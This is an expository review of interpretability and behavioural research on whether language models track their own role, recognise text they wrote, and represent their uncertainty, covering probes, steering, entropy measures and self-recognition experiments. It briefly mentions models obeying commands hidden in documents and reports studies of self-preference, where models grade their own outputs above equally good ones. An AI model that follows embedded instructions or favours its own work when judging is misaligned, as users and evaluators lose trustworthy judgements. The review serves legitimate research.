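# The evidence on whether language models represent their own role, past outputs and uncertainty

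## What it means for a language model to represent its role, its outputs and its uncertainty

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer as an assistant. Its input is a single stream of text that mixes its own earlier answers with users' messages, the developer's instructions, documents and the output of software tools. Researchers have begun to ask whether the model internally tracks which role it is playing, which words it produced, and how sure it was of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, point out that a model that loses track of where text came from may obey commands hidden in a document as if the user had given them.

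### How a chat model processes a conversation

A chat model receives the messages in a conversation joined end to end. *Chat templates*, a guide from the software company Hugging Face, explains that the model continues this sequence of tokens just as any other language model does. The sequence is a chat because it contains role tags, special tokens that mark where a role's text begins or ends. A role identifies text as system (standing instructions), user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. Each developer chooses its own tags. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that this variety helps experimenters, because an effect found in several model families cannot come from the quirks of one set of tags.

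OpenAI's guide to its gpt-oss models includes an example of how a conversation is formatted. A user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the model answers "2 + 2 = 4.", and the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?" To answer the second question, the model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in which tags and the word "user" or "assistant" introduce each message. The sequence ends with an "assistant" header that has no message after it, which cues the model to reply. Hugging Face warns that without this header, some models may continue the user's message instead. The model had also written a line of reasoning before its first answer ("Simple arithmetic. Provide answer."). OpenAI tells developers to delete such reasoning before the next turn, except around tool calls, so the model gets back an incomplete record of what it wrote.

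The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vectors at each token and layer are called the model's activations. In every layer, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content, for each position. At later positions, it compares a query with the earlier keys and takes in a mixture of the earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. This operation, called attention, lets a token late in the conversation draw on something early in it. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. It uses the last layer's vector at the final position to produce a probability distribution over the next token. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

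This procedure does not record who wrote each token. Suppose a developer puts "2 + 2 = 4." in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it, which is called a prefill. The model computes the same activations for the sentence as it would if it had generated the sentence itself, because activations depend only on the tokens up to that point. If a model can distinguish its own words from a prefill, it must do so using the tokens and what it has computed about them.

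A language model could represent its role, its authorship of a text and its confidence in several ways, though experiments must establish whether a given model uses any of them. If the assistant's answer is "2 + 2 = 4.", the activations at the answer's tokens could encode the role, since each token can attend to the word "assistant" in the header. Authorship could be detected from how well the text matches the model's predictions. Just before the "4", the model gave some probability to "4", and later layers and positions can register whether the token that followed was the likely one. If a developer had prefilled "2 + 2 = 5." instead, the role tags would be the same, but the text would match the predictions poorly. The stored keys and values of the question might also hold a plan for the answer, which the model could compare with the actual answer. The probability distribution is an obvious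 place to look for confidence, but activations at the end of the question could also encode it before the answer begins.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first train a model only to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Tracking who is speaking in a novel or an interview helps the model predict the next line, but marking one of the speakers as itself would help little. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) relates this to a lack of feedback. During this first training, the model's outputs don't affect what it reads next, because the next token always comes from the corpus.

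This indifference is harmless for prediction and causes errors in action. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through a small case. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a predictor trained on records of the expert learns that an opened box always contains the prize. Now let the predictor choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 with probability ½, and then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, as evidence about the boxes. Its probability of finding the prize goes to 1. The correct value is still ½. To get it, the predictor must treat its choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no news about what was already in the box:

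P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. Their imagined fast-food assistant samples the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats it as a fact about the menu. The argument concerns an ideal predictor that cannot see what the expert saw, so it does not show how much the problem affects a real network. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested the problem on a small scale with a game in which an agent must open a padlock without knowing its code. Further training on the model's own outputs reduced the delusion.

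Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, and it treats the speakers unequally. In a common form of it, the developer shows the model whole conversations but scores it only on the assistant's words. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the training loss (the quantity that training makes small) as

L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), with the sum taken only over tokens tⱼ in the assistant's turns.

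In the arithmetic exchange, the tokens of "2 + 2 = 4." count towards the loss, while the user's two questions shape the prediction without adding to the loss. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model of that name, describes the same masking of the prompt. The practice is not universal. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, scoring only the assistant's messages is an option that the developer switches on. When developers use reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones, so the model's earlier tokens are both its output and its input.

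Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a base model as able to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that a model trained this way could benefit from recognising on-policy text, meaning text it has generated in the present context, and they report that post-trained models make more concentrated predictions on such text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) interprets self-recognition in post-trained models as recognition of the Assistant character, which may be narrower than recognition of the model itself.

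### Entropy and surprise

Two quantities describe how sure a model is of the next token and how well the actual token fits its prediction. Suppose the model is about to answer "What about 9 / 2?" and only three first tokens are possible.

| Token | Probability p | Surprise, −ln p | p × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9" | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| "It" | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| "That" | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

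The surprise of the token that appears is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution. Its formula is H = −Σ p ln p, the sum of the last column, here 0.80 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Equal probabilities would give the maximum for three tokens, ln 3 or 1.10 nats. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give only 0.11 nats.

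Entropy is also the expected average surprise when the software samples text from the model's own distribution. If somebody else writes the text, the average surprise can differ from the entropy. For example, a writer who began with "That" seven times in ten and with "9" only once, the reverse of the model's probabilities, would produce an average surprise of 1.97 nats, compared with an entropy of 0.80. A gap like this, accumulated over a long passage, is a possible but imperfect clue to authorship. Text by another writer who always chose the most likely token would produce less surprise than the model's own sampled text, as would a passage the model has memorised.

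Low entropy also differs from confidence in an answer. In the table, the model may be quite confident that 9 / 2 is 4.5 and uncertain only about how to start the sentence.

### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a classifier that an experimenter trains to read a property from a model's activations. The experimenter runs the model on many texts with known labels (say, "assistant" or "user"), records the activations at one layer, fits the classifier to part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes the usual inference that if the classifier does well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. But *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that a complex probe may achieve high accuracy with features the network does not use. This is one reason most studies prefer linear probes, which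 only take a weighted sum of the activations.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector by recording activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting the activations on a control prompt. Lindsey uses the term concept injection for adding such a vector and then testing whether the model reports the concept. Any large enough change to the activations will disturb a network, so a steering result means little without a comparison. Li and colleagues, for instance, compared their edits with edits along random directions.

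Patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Asvin G. and Lindsey overwrote the stored keys and values at the tokens of a user's question with those from a different question, leaving the text of the answer unchanged. If the model's later behaviour shifts towards what the other question would have produced, information that affects this behaviour passes through the patched positions. The substituted activations come from a real run, so patching is less likely than steering to put the network into a state it would never reach. It can still create odd combinations, such as a plan for one topic followed by an answer on another.

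### Three tests for a representation

Saying that a language model represents something can be a weaker or stronger claim. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four conditions an internal state might meet: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but not in a format that lets a simple decoder read out the object's identity until the brain has processed them further. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation in language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out and partly criticises, also include information and use.

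A model passes the reading test if one can read the information from its activations. Most of the evidence comes from probes. The test is fairly easy to pass, because activations contain a lot of information about the text, most of it irrelevant to any particular question.

A model passes the intervention test if changing the information changes its behaviour in the predicted direction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains use as a drop in performance after an intervention removes the information. Requiring a predicted direction is stricter, because almost any damage lowers performance. But a model can still pass without representing its own state. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who stimulates the neurons behind the word "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model answers "I am thinking about love", perhaps only because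 the stimulation made that word likely once the sentence had begun.

The outside-reader test is whether the information concerns the model itself or is a property of the text that any reader could compute. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of someone whose temperature is taken while they sleep, and who wakes, reads the thermometer and announces a fever. The report is correct and is caused by the sleeper's own state, but anyone in the room could have made it. Under their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, was high or low. The models nearly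 always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence.

The usual way to run the outside-reader test is to give a second model the same evidence about the first. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a tie can mislead. It trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. In most cases, the other model's activations worked about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions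 and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe using the other model's activations could succeed by predicting whether that other model would be correct. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations gave a modest advantage for facts (about 5%) and none for mathematics.

Any reader can see which message carries the assistant's tag, so a test for role has to check whether the model treats that role as its own or merely as one label among several. Li and colleagues therefore compare how far the Assistant's version of a message is from the User's and System's versions with how far those two are from each other. The texts need not be the model's own work, so the comparison concerns assigned role, not authorship.

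A finding can pass the reading test and fail the other two, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers a thousand division problems like 9 / 2, and a probe on its activations at the end of each question predicts well whether the answer will be right. The finding passes the reading test. The experimenters then steer along the probe's direction, and the model gives the same answers with the same stated confidence, so the finding fails the intervention test. Finally, they train a probe on a different model's activations, and it predicts the first model's mistakes equally well because both probes have picked up the number of digits in the problem. The finding therefore fails the outside-reader test, and "the model knows when it is about to be wrong" would be a poor description of the result. The mathematical results of Ashuach and colleagues resemble this outside-reader failure. Asvin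 G. and Lindsey found something like the intervention failure in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They could easily read output entropy from the model's activations, but steering along the directions they found barely changed the entropy, whereas steering along directions for how surprising the incoming token was did change it. A failed attempt at steering is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model may use the same information in a form that the chosen vector misses.

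The three tests concern what information a system's internal states carry and what those states do. They don't bear on consciousness, because a model could pass all three whether or not it has subjective experience. Li and colleagues leave subjective experience aside because there is no accepted way to test for it from the outside, and Lindsey doesn't try to settle the question either.

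## Asking models whether they wrote a text

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises its own writing is to show it a text and ask. In the tests described here, the text arrives inside a user's message in a fresh conversation. The model has no record of writing it and has to judge from the words alone. (Detecting a prefill in the assistant's own turn is a different task, which a later section covers.)

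### Choosing from a pair and judging a single text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used both common forms of the test. In the pair test, the model sees two texts on the same subject and picks the one it wrote, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the single-text test, the model sees one text and says whether it wrote it, answering "yes" or "no" or, in some versions, "me" or "someone else".

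A model can score well at picking its own text from a pair without recognizing its own style. If its texts are usually longer or better than the alternatives, picking the longer or better one will work. The order of the texts also affects the choice. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama-2-7b-chat in 89%, averaged over this task and a similar one about quality. Llama-2-7b-chat was therefore mostly choosing by position. The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the probabilities the model gives to its own text, but the score of a strongly biased model then depends on small differences between those probabilities.

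The single-text test removes the comparison but depends on how willing the model is to claim anything. GPT-4 hardly ever claimed a text, its own included, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned the other way. The score to beat also depends on the mix of texts. If one text in ten is the model's own, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues worked around the bias by comparing the probability of "yes" on the model's own text with the probability of "yes" on somebody else's:

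score = p(own) / (p(own) + p(other)).

When asked whether it wrote a summary, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.02 for its own summary and 0.01 for a human's. It would answer "no" both times but still score 0.67, which is 0.02 divided by the sum of the two probabilities. A good score therefore shows that something about the text moves the answer in the right direction, but not that the model would give a user the right answer.

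### Early results and the influence of quality

Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM (BBC articles). GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the other two models and humans with 73.5% accuracy. All three models distinguished their summaries most easily from human ones. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from the other models', and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries from GPT-4's.

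Panickssery and colleagues mainly studied self-preference, the tendency of a model that grades texts to score its own above others that human readers consider equally good. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, reaching over 90% accuracy with 500 training articles, and found that self-preference rose linearly with recognition. They suspected that the models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, and these copies fell on the same line. This makes it unlikely that training on recognition created the link by itself. But a third property, such as how firmly a model commits to one of two options, could produce the same line by affecting both scores. The researchers accept that the correlation does not prove their hypothesis.

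They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the CNN/DailyMail summaries or on Llama 2. A model can read a label without recognising its own writing, so this experiment is more relevant to models' leniency toward their own work, which a later section covers.

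*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) reached a more negative conclusion. The researchers based their test on the security questions a bank might ask a customer. Ten models each wrote questions meant to draw out an answer that the model could later identify as its own. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that revealed a model's name and varied the order of the options.

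To compare tests of different sizes, they assumed that a model gives every candidate answer a score and picks the highest. The scores of other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score of its own answer from one with mean X and the same variance. With two candidates, this implies

accuracy = Φ(X / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with no self-recognition has X = 0 and scores 50%, while X = 1 gives 76%.

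Several models scored above chance, but others scored well below it, whereas a model that simply couldn't recognise its own answers would score near chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. So GPT-3.5 could tell the two answers apart and tended to claim the one it hadn't written. The order of preference was similar across models and resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the main exception. It changed little when the researchers instead asked models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the answer they judged best. Panickssery and colleagues' results partly fit this, since the weaker models in their study also had trouble telling their own work from that of stronger ones.

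### An activation vector that changes claims of authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tried to remove these confounds from tests of a single small model, using summaries and continuations of human texts from four datasets. At first, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was surprisingly good at picking out its own text from a pair, whether the other text was by a human or another model. But its texts were often longer, and it was using length as a cue. After they trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, the model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its own texts from those of other chat models, though it could still distinguish them from human writing.

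The researchers also checked perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise. It would have been a useful clue, since the model's own text had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs with human text in the dataset of continuations. Yet the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's answers never exceeded 0.16, and in most comparisons the model did worse than it would have by relying on perplexity alone.

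The single-text test measured how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one, so guessing would again give 50%.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B (base model) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly (summaries and extracts from Wikipedia) | 52.3% (not significant) | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

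Ackerman and Panickssery infer from the base model's failure that the chat model learned its own style during post-training. This is plausible, but the base model might have failed because it has no training in answering questions put to "you". Their inference gets some support from the base model's answers when text lengths varied. Those answers also depended on length, but the model wrongly took the longer texts for somebody else's.

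They then looked for a representation of this judgement inside the chat model. Using 290 pairs that the model had judged correctly, they subtracted its average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own texts, and removed the parts tied to answer words such as "Yes" and "Me". Adding the resulting vector around layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written every test text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, regardless of who the author was. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the unsteered model suggested a journalist, while the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the vector did not make the model agree more often in an unrelated task about people's names.

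When the researchers instead deleted the vector's direction from the activations, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, again regardless of the true author. So the vector passes the intervention test as a control on what the model claims. The evidence that it helps the model answer accurately is weaker, because a vector that raises or lowers claims on all texts alike could be changing the model's general tendency to say "mine". Deleting it from the tokens of the texts themselves made the model less confident in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

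There is better evidence that the vector affects how the model reads. Ackerman and Panickssery added it to the tokens of one text, but not at the position where the model answers. In the pair test, this could change which text the model picked, even though the answer is just "1" or "2" and contains no word for self. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it in the opposite direction were unpleasant or technical. The vector seems to track how closely a text resembles what post-training taught the model to write.

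A model's activations may contain more information about authorship than its answers do. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) averaged the activations of four small open models over short news summaries and trained a linear classifier to separate each model's own summaries from human ones. Without the original article in the context, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.986 and 1, whereas perplexity was no better than chance for the three Llama models. This separation is much clearer than in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers about similar BBC summaries, 61% of which were correct, though the models and measures differ. The finding easily passes the reading test, but every alternative text was written by a human, so the classifier may be detecting machine writing in general. Ardoin and colleagues also did not check whether a different model's activations would work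 as well.

### How Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges text by its own personas

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, from June 2026, is the most detailed study of what such judgements depend on. It tests one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using a single-text test on one-sentence summaries of news articles. It measures the probability that the model answers "Me", averaged over about 30 summaries for each kind of text.

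With no persona in the system prompt, the model's score for claiming a text as its own was 0.85 to 0.88 on its own summaries, including those sampled at temperatures up to 1. The score was near zero on human writing and on famous texts the model had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence. It was higher, at 0.16, on a separate set of 20 human summaries described in an appendix. The model's entropy is also very low on memorised texts, so low entropy alone can't explain why it claims a text.

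The main experiment tested which texts the model claims to have written when it plays a character. The model summarised 30 articles under each of 22 system prompts of the form "You are a pirate", with characters including a librarian, a professor, a dragon, a poet and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries under each of the same 22 prompts and as the plain Assistant. Each persona claimed its own summaries more often than any other persona claimed them, at an average rate of 0.78. The personas otherwise split into two groups. The Assistant, librarian, professor and a few others claimed one another's texts, and many of the colourful characters also claimed one another's, but there were almost no claims between the two groups.

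Some of the individual values are odd. The first two rows below come from a smaller panel of ten personas.

| Who wrote the summary | Who judged it | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Assistant | 0.89 |
| Pirate | Assistant | 0.05 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.97 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.30 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.96 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.18 |

If the model's answers depended only on how similar the two voices are, the pirate persona would claim the dragon's text about as often as the dragon persona claims the pirate's.

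The study's explanation starts with the Assistant as judge. For each persona p, it computes an entropy gap,

ΔH = H_Assistant(text by p) − H_p(text by p),

where H is the average entropy of the model's predictions while it reads the summary under the given persona. The gap is large when the Assistant finds the continuation of a text much more open than the persona that wrote it does. To take invented numbers, if the model's average entropy on a pirate's summary is 1.5 nats as the Assistant and 0.9 as the pirate, the gap is 0.6. Across the 22 personas, the gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the Assistant's claims, so the Assistant disowned the texts on which the gap was large. The distance between the persona's activations and the Assistant's, at an early layer, predicted the claims slightly better (−0.88).

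One might expect the same rule to work for other judges, with the dragon, say, disowning texts that it predicts much less sharply than their writers do. It works for the professor, the academic and the librarian, who are close to the Assistant, and fails for the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare. For those judges, the best of the three predictors tried compares the judge with the Assistant and ignores the writer:

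advantage = H_Assistant(text) − H_judge(text).

On this account, the pirate claims a text if the model predicts it more sharply as a pirate than as the Assistant. The author also tried each of the 22 other personas as the reference in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight judges least like the Assistant, the Assistant ranked among the three best references, and no other persona did as well overall. The author found no such reference for the Assistant itself. The base model, an obvious candidate, ranked between 11th and 19th for the judges most like the Assistant.

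The study speculates that the model runs something like a likelihood-ratio test, comparing how probable the text is if its current persona wrote it with how probable it is if the Assistant did. Part of the supporting argument is that researchers define a persona's vector by its difference from the Assistant, which would make the Assistant the one alternative the model can always reach. But the researchers chose that starting point and could have measured every persona from the librarian instead. The entropy comparison, where the Assistant works well as a reference, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this choice. Even there the fit is modest, with a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual claims for a judge left out of the fitting.

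The evidence from the matrix is correlational and comes from one model. An appendix adds a steering experiment on 40 summaries, half of them written by humans. Steering the model along a direction associated with low entropy raised its claims of authorship to about 0.99 for both its own summaries and the human ones, and steering the opposite way lowered both to about 0.05. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised claims on human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, reduced the model's claims on its own summaries. Like Ackerman and Panickssery's vector, this direction changes how readily the model says "Me". The experiment doesn't establish that the model judges a text by comparing entropies.

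The study also did not run the outside-reader test. Another model, given the prompt "You are a pirate" and a summary, might predict the pirate's claims quite well based only on whether a pirate would write like that.

### "I wrote this" and "I could have written this"

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also labelled its base model's summaries as its own, with about the same confidence as for texts it had written. It had not written those summaries as the Assistant, so a system that identified its own outputs should have rejected them. The author interprets the result as the model recognising text it could have produced.

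This kind of test probably can't show more than whether a model can judge how probable a text would be if it were the writer. In a fresh conversation, nothing remains of the process that produced the text. Suppose a model and an identical copy of it each write a summary of an article, and the two summaries are equally typical. If an experimenter showed the model both summaries a week later, the model could not tell from the words which one it wrote. The test can still show how narrow a category the model recognises, whether that is machine text in general, text from one developer's models, or text from this exact model.

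*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that it is contested whether chat models can manage the narrowest category. The main negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on texts written only by those models, a tenth by each. When asked yes-or-no questions about whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500. Both figures are below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no".

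That comparison is strict, so these accuracies don't rule out a weak ability. A model that claimed 40% of its own texts and 20% of everybody else's would be twice as likely to claim a text it had written, but its accuracy would be only 76%. The second task of Bai and colleagues, naming the writer from a list of the ten models, gives stronger evidence against such an ability, because the models were right only 10% to 11% of the time. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all of its own texts without distinguishing them from the others. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled out its own name because "gpt-5 isn't released yet".

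This bias complicates a more favourable result in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026). A Claude model with no training on the task sorted political analyses by author and correctly labelled 79.1% of its own, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The paper treats the difference as evidence of self-recognition, but a model biased towards answering "Claude" would label more of Claude's texts correctly even if it didn't recognise them. The benchmark in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a different limitation. In it, 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, choose between a human original and their own continuation, which a model could do by telling machine text from human text, without recognising its own.

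In the closest test of newer models, the models had to identify which model wrote a text, rather than say whether they wrote it themselves. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers, and asked five models to name the writer without a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59%. These results are far better than those of Bai and colleagues, though the two studies used different models, texts and prompts.

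Recognition at this level is not self-recognition in any strong sense. Opus 5.5 and Argon did almost equally well across the same three developers' texts, so any special advantage either had with its own developer's texts was probably small. The detectors usually couldn't name the exact model either. Opus 5.5 did so for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five detectors, named the right model for one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. The detectors tended to name an older model from the same developer, as expected if they had learned these styles from their training data. They also attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. If a Claude model used the same cues to answer "did you write this?", it would probably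 claim many of Kimi's texts too.

Models can also recognise human writers. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. For public reviews and stories, Desai and colleagues found that a model's success depended heavily on how familiar it said it was with the author. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can recognise famous authors from short passages, and *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* found that it does so at some of the same layers and token positions as its judgements about itself. That suggests the positive results may arise because the model recognises the Assistant much as it recognises any writer whose style it has learned, and has also learned to call that writer "me".

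## How a model's predictions change when it reads its own text

When a model is asked who wrote a text, its answer depends partly on how readily it says "me". Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring the model's predictions instead. They feed a finished text into the model token by token and record the entropy of its prediction at each position. If the average entropy is lower on the model's own text than on similar text by other models, the predictions carry information about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey reported a series of experiments of this kind in May 2026.

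### Lower entropy in the Assistant's role

Post-training generally makes a model's output less varied. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and post-trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models by their branching factor. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which covers the same work, defines the branching factor as the exponential of the average entropy. This is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, so an entropy of 0 gives one and 0.69 nats gives two. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the narrowing depends heavily on the context, whereas earlier research treated it as a general loss of diversity.

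A small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, played the user in conversations on 30 topics, while each of five post-trained models played the assistant. The five models' predictions had lower entropy on the assistant's turns than on the user's. The difference was larger between chat and web pages. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text without a chat template. These medians are equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 equally likely tokens in its own answers and 5.7 in the web text.

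Neither contrast isolates authorship. In the conversations, the model wrote the assistant's turns and Qwen wrote the user's, so role and authorship changed together. In the comparison with web pages, the subject matter, style and template changed too.

According to the paper's abstract, on-policy entropy is three to four times lower than off-policy entropy across model families and size classes. The paper doesn't specify which comparison produced this figure, but it most likely came from a broad contrast like the ones above. When the researchers compared a model's own answers with other models' answers to the same prompts, the entropy gap was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats in the largest models. That could still be a fourfold difference (0.1 against 0.4 nats, for example). But the smallest models showed no gap, so "three to four times" can't describe the effect of authorship at every size.

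### Five models read one another's answers

In the more controlled experiment, five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?" and "What is the meaning of life?" The models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. Llama then read each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without a chat template.

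In all three formats, Llama's entropy was much lower when it read its own answers than when it read the other models'. The gap was largest in the assistant's turn, and putting an answer there lowered the entropy further. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the role and the author each contribute.

When the base version of Llama was given the same texts, its entropy was nearly the same whoever had written the answer, and the format made only a modest difference. The post-trained model's answers therefore aren't especially predictable to a closely related model. This comparison can't show whether base models respond to their own text, because the base model hadn't written any of these answers.

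With only one post-trained reader, the result could arise because Llama writes in a plain style that is easy for any chat model to continue. Each of the five models therefore read the answers of all five in the assistant's turn. The invented numbers below, for two models A and B, show why this design matters.

| Mean entropy in nats (invented) | A reads | B reads |
|---|---|---|
| If A's style is easier for everyone: text by A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
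| If A's style is easier for everyone: text by B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If each model responds to its own text: text by A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| If each model responds to its own text: text by B | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Testing only model A would give the same numbers whether its entropy is lowest on its own text because it wrote that text or because the style is easy to predict. Testing model B on the same texts separates these explanations, because an easy style would also give B its lowest entropy on A's text.

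All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers. This can't be because some models write more predictable answers in general, since all five would then have had their lowest entropy on the same model's answers. Chance is also unlikely, since if each model's lowest entropy had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, the probability of all five matching would have been (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

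The reciprocal design partly substitutes for the outside-reader test because it shows that the drop in entropy depends on which model reads which text, so the same text wouldn't produce the drop in every model. But another model might still identify the author from the style, and the experiment doesn't show that the author would do so any better.

### Growth with size and training

The researchers repeated the comparison with eleven post-trained models in four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct had about the same entropy on their own answers as on other models', or slightly more. Larger models had lower entropy on their own answers, and the gap grew with each size class, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters. Measured by the branching factor, the largest models had about 1.1 to 1.5 times as many plausible next tokens on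 other models' answers as on their own.

The choice of comparison texts complicates this trend. At every model size, these texts came from the five models in the reciprocal experiment, the smallest of which has 27 billion parameters. A small model's own answers were therefore compared with those of much larger models, which may be more fluent and easier to predict. This could hide some of the effect in small models. Having models of the same size read one another's answers would remove the problem.

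*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters for miscalibration, a mismatch between the entropy of the text a model generates and its average log loss on human text. Larger models accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones, so a general improvement in calibration is not an obvious explanation for why the gap grows with model size.

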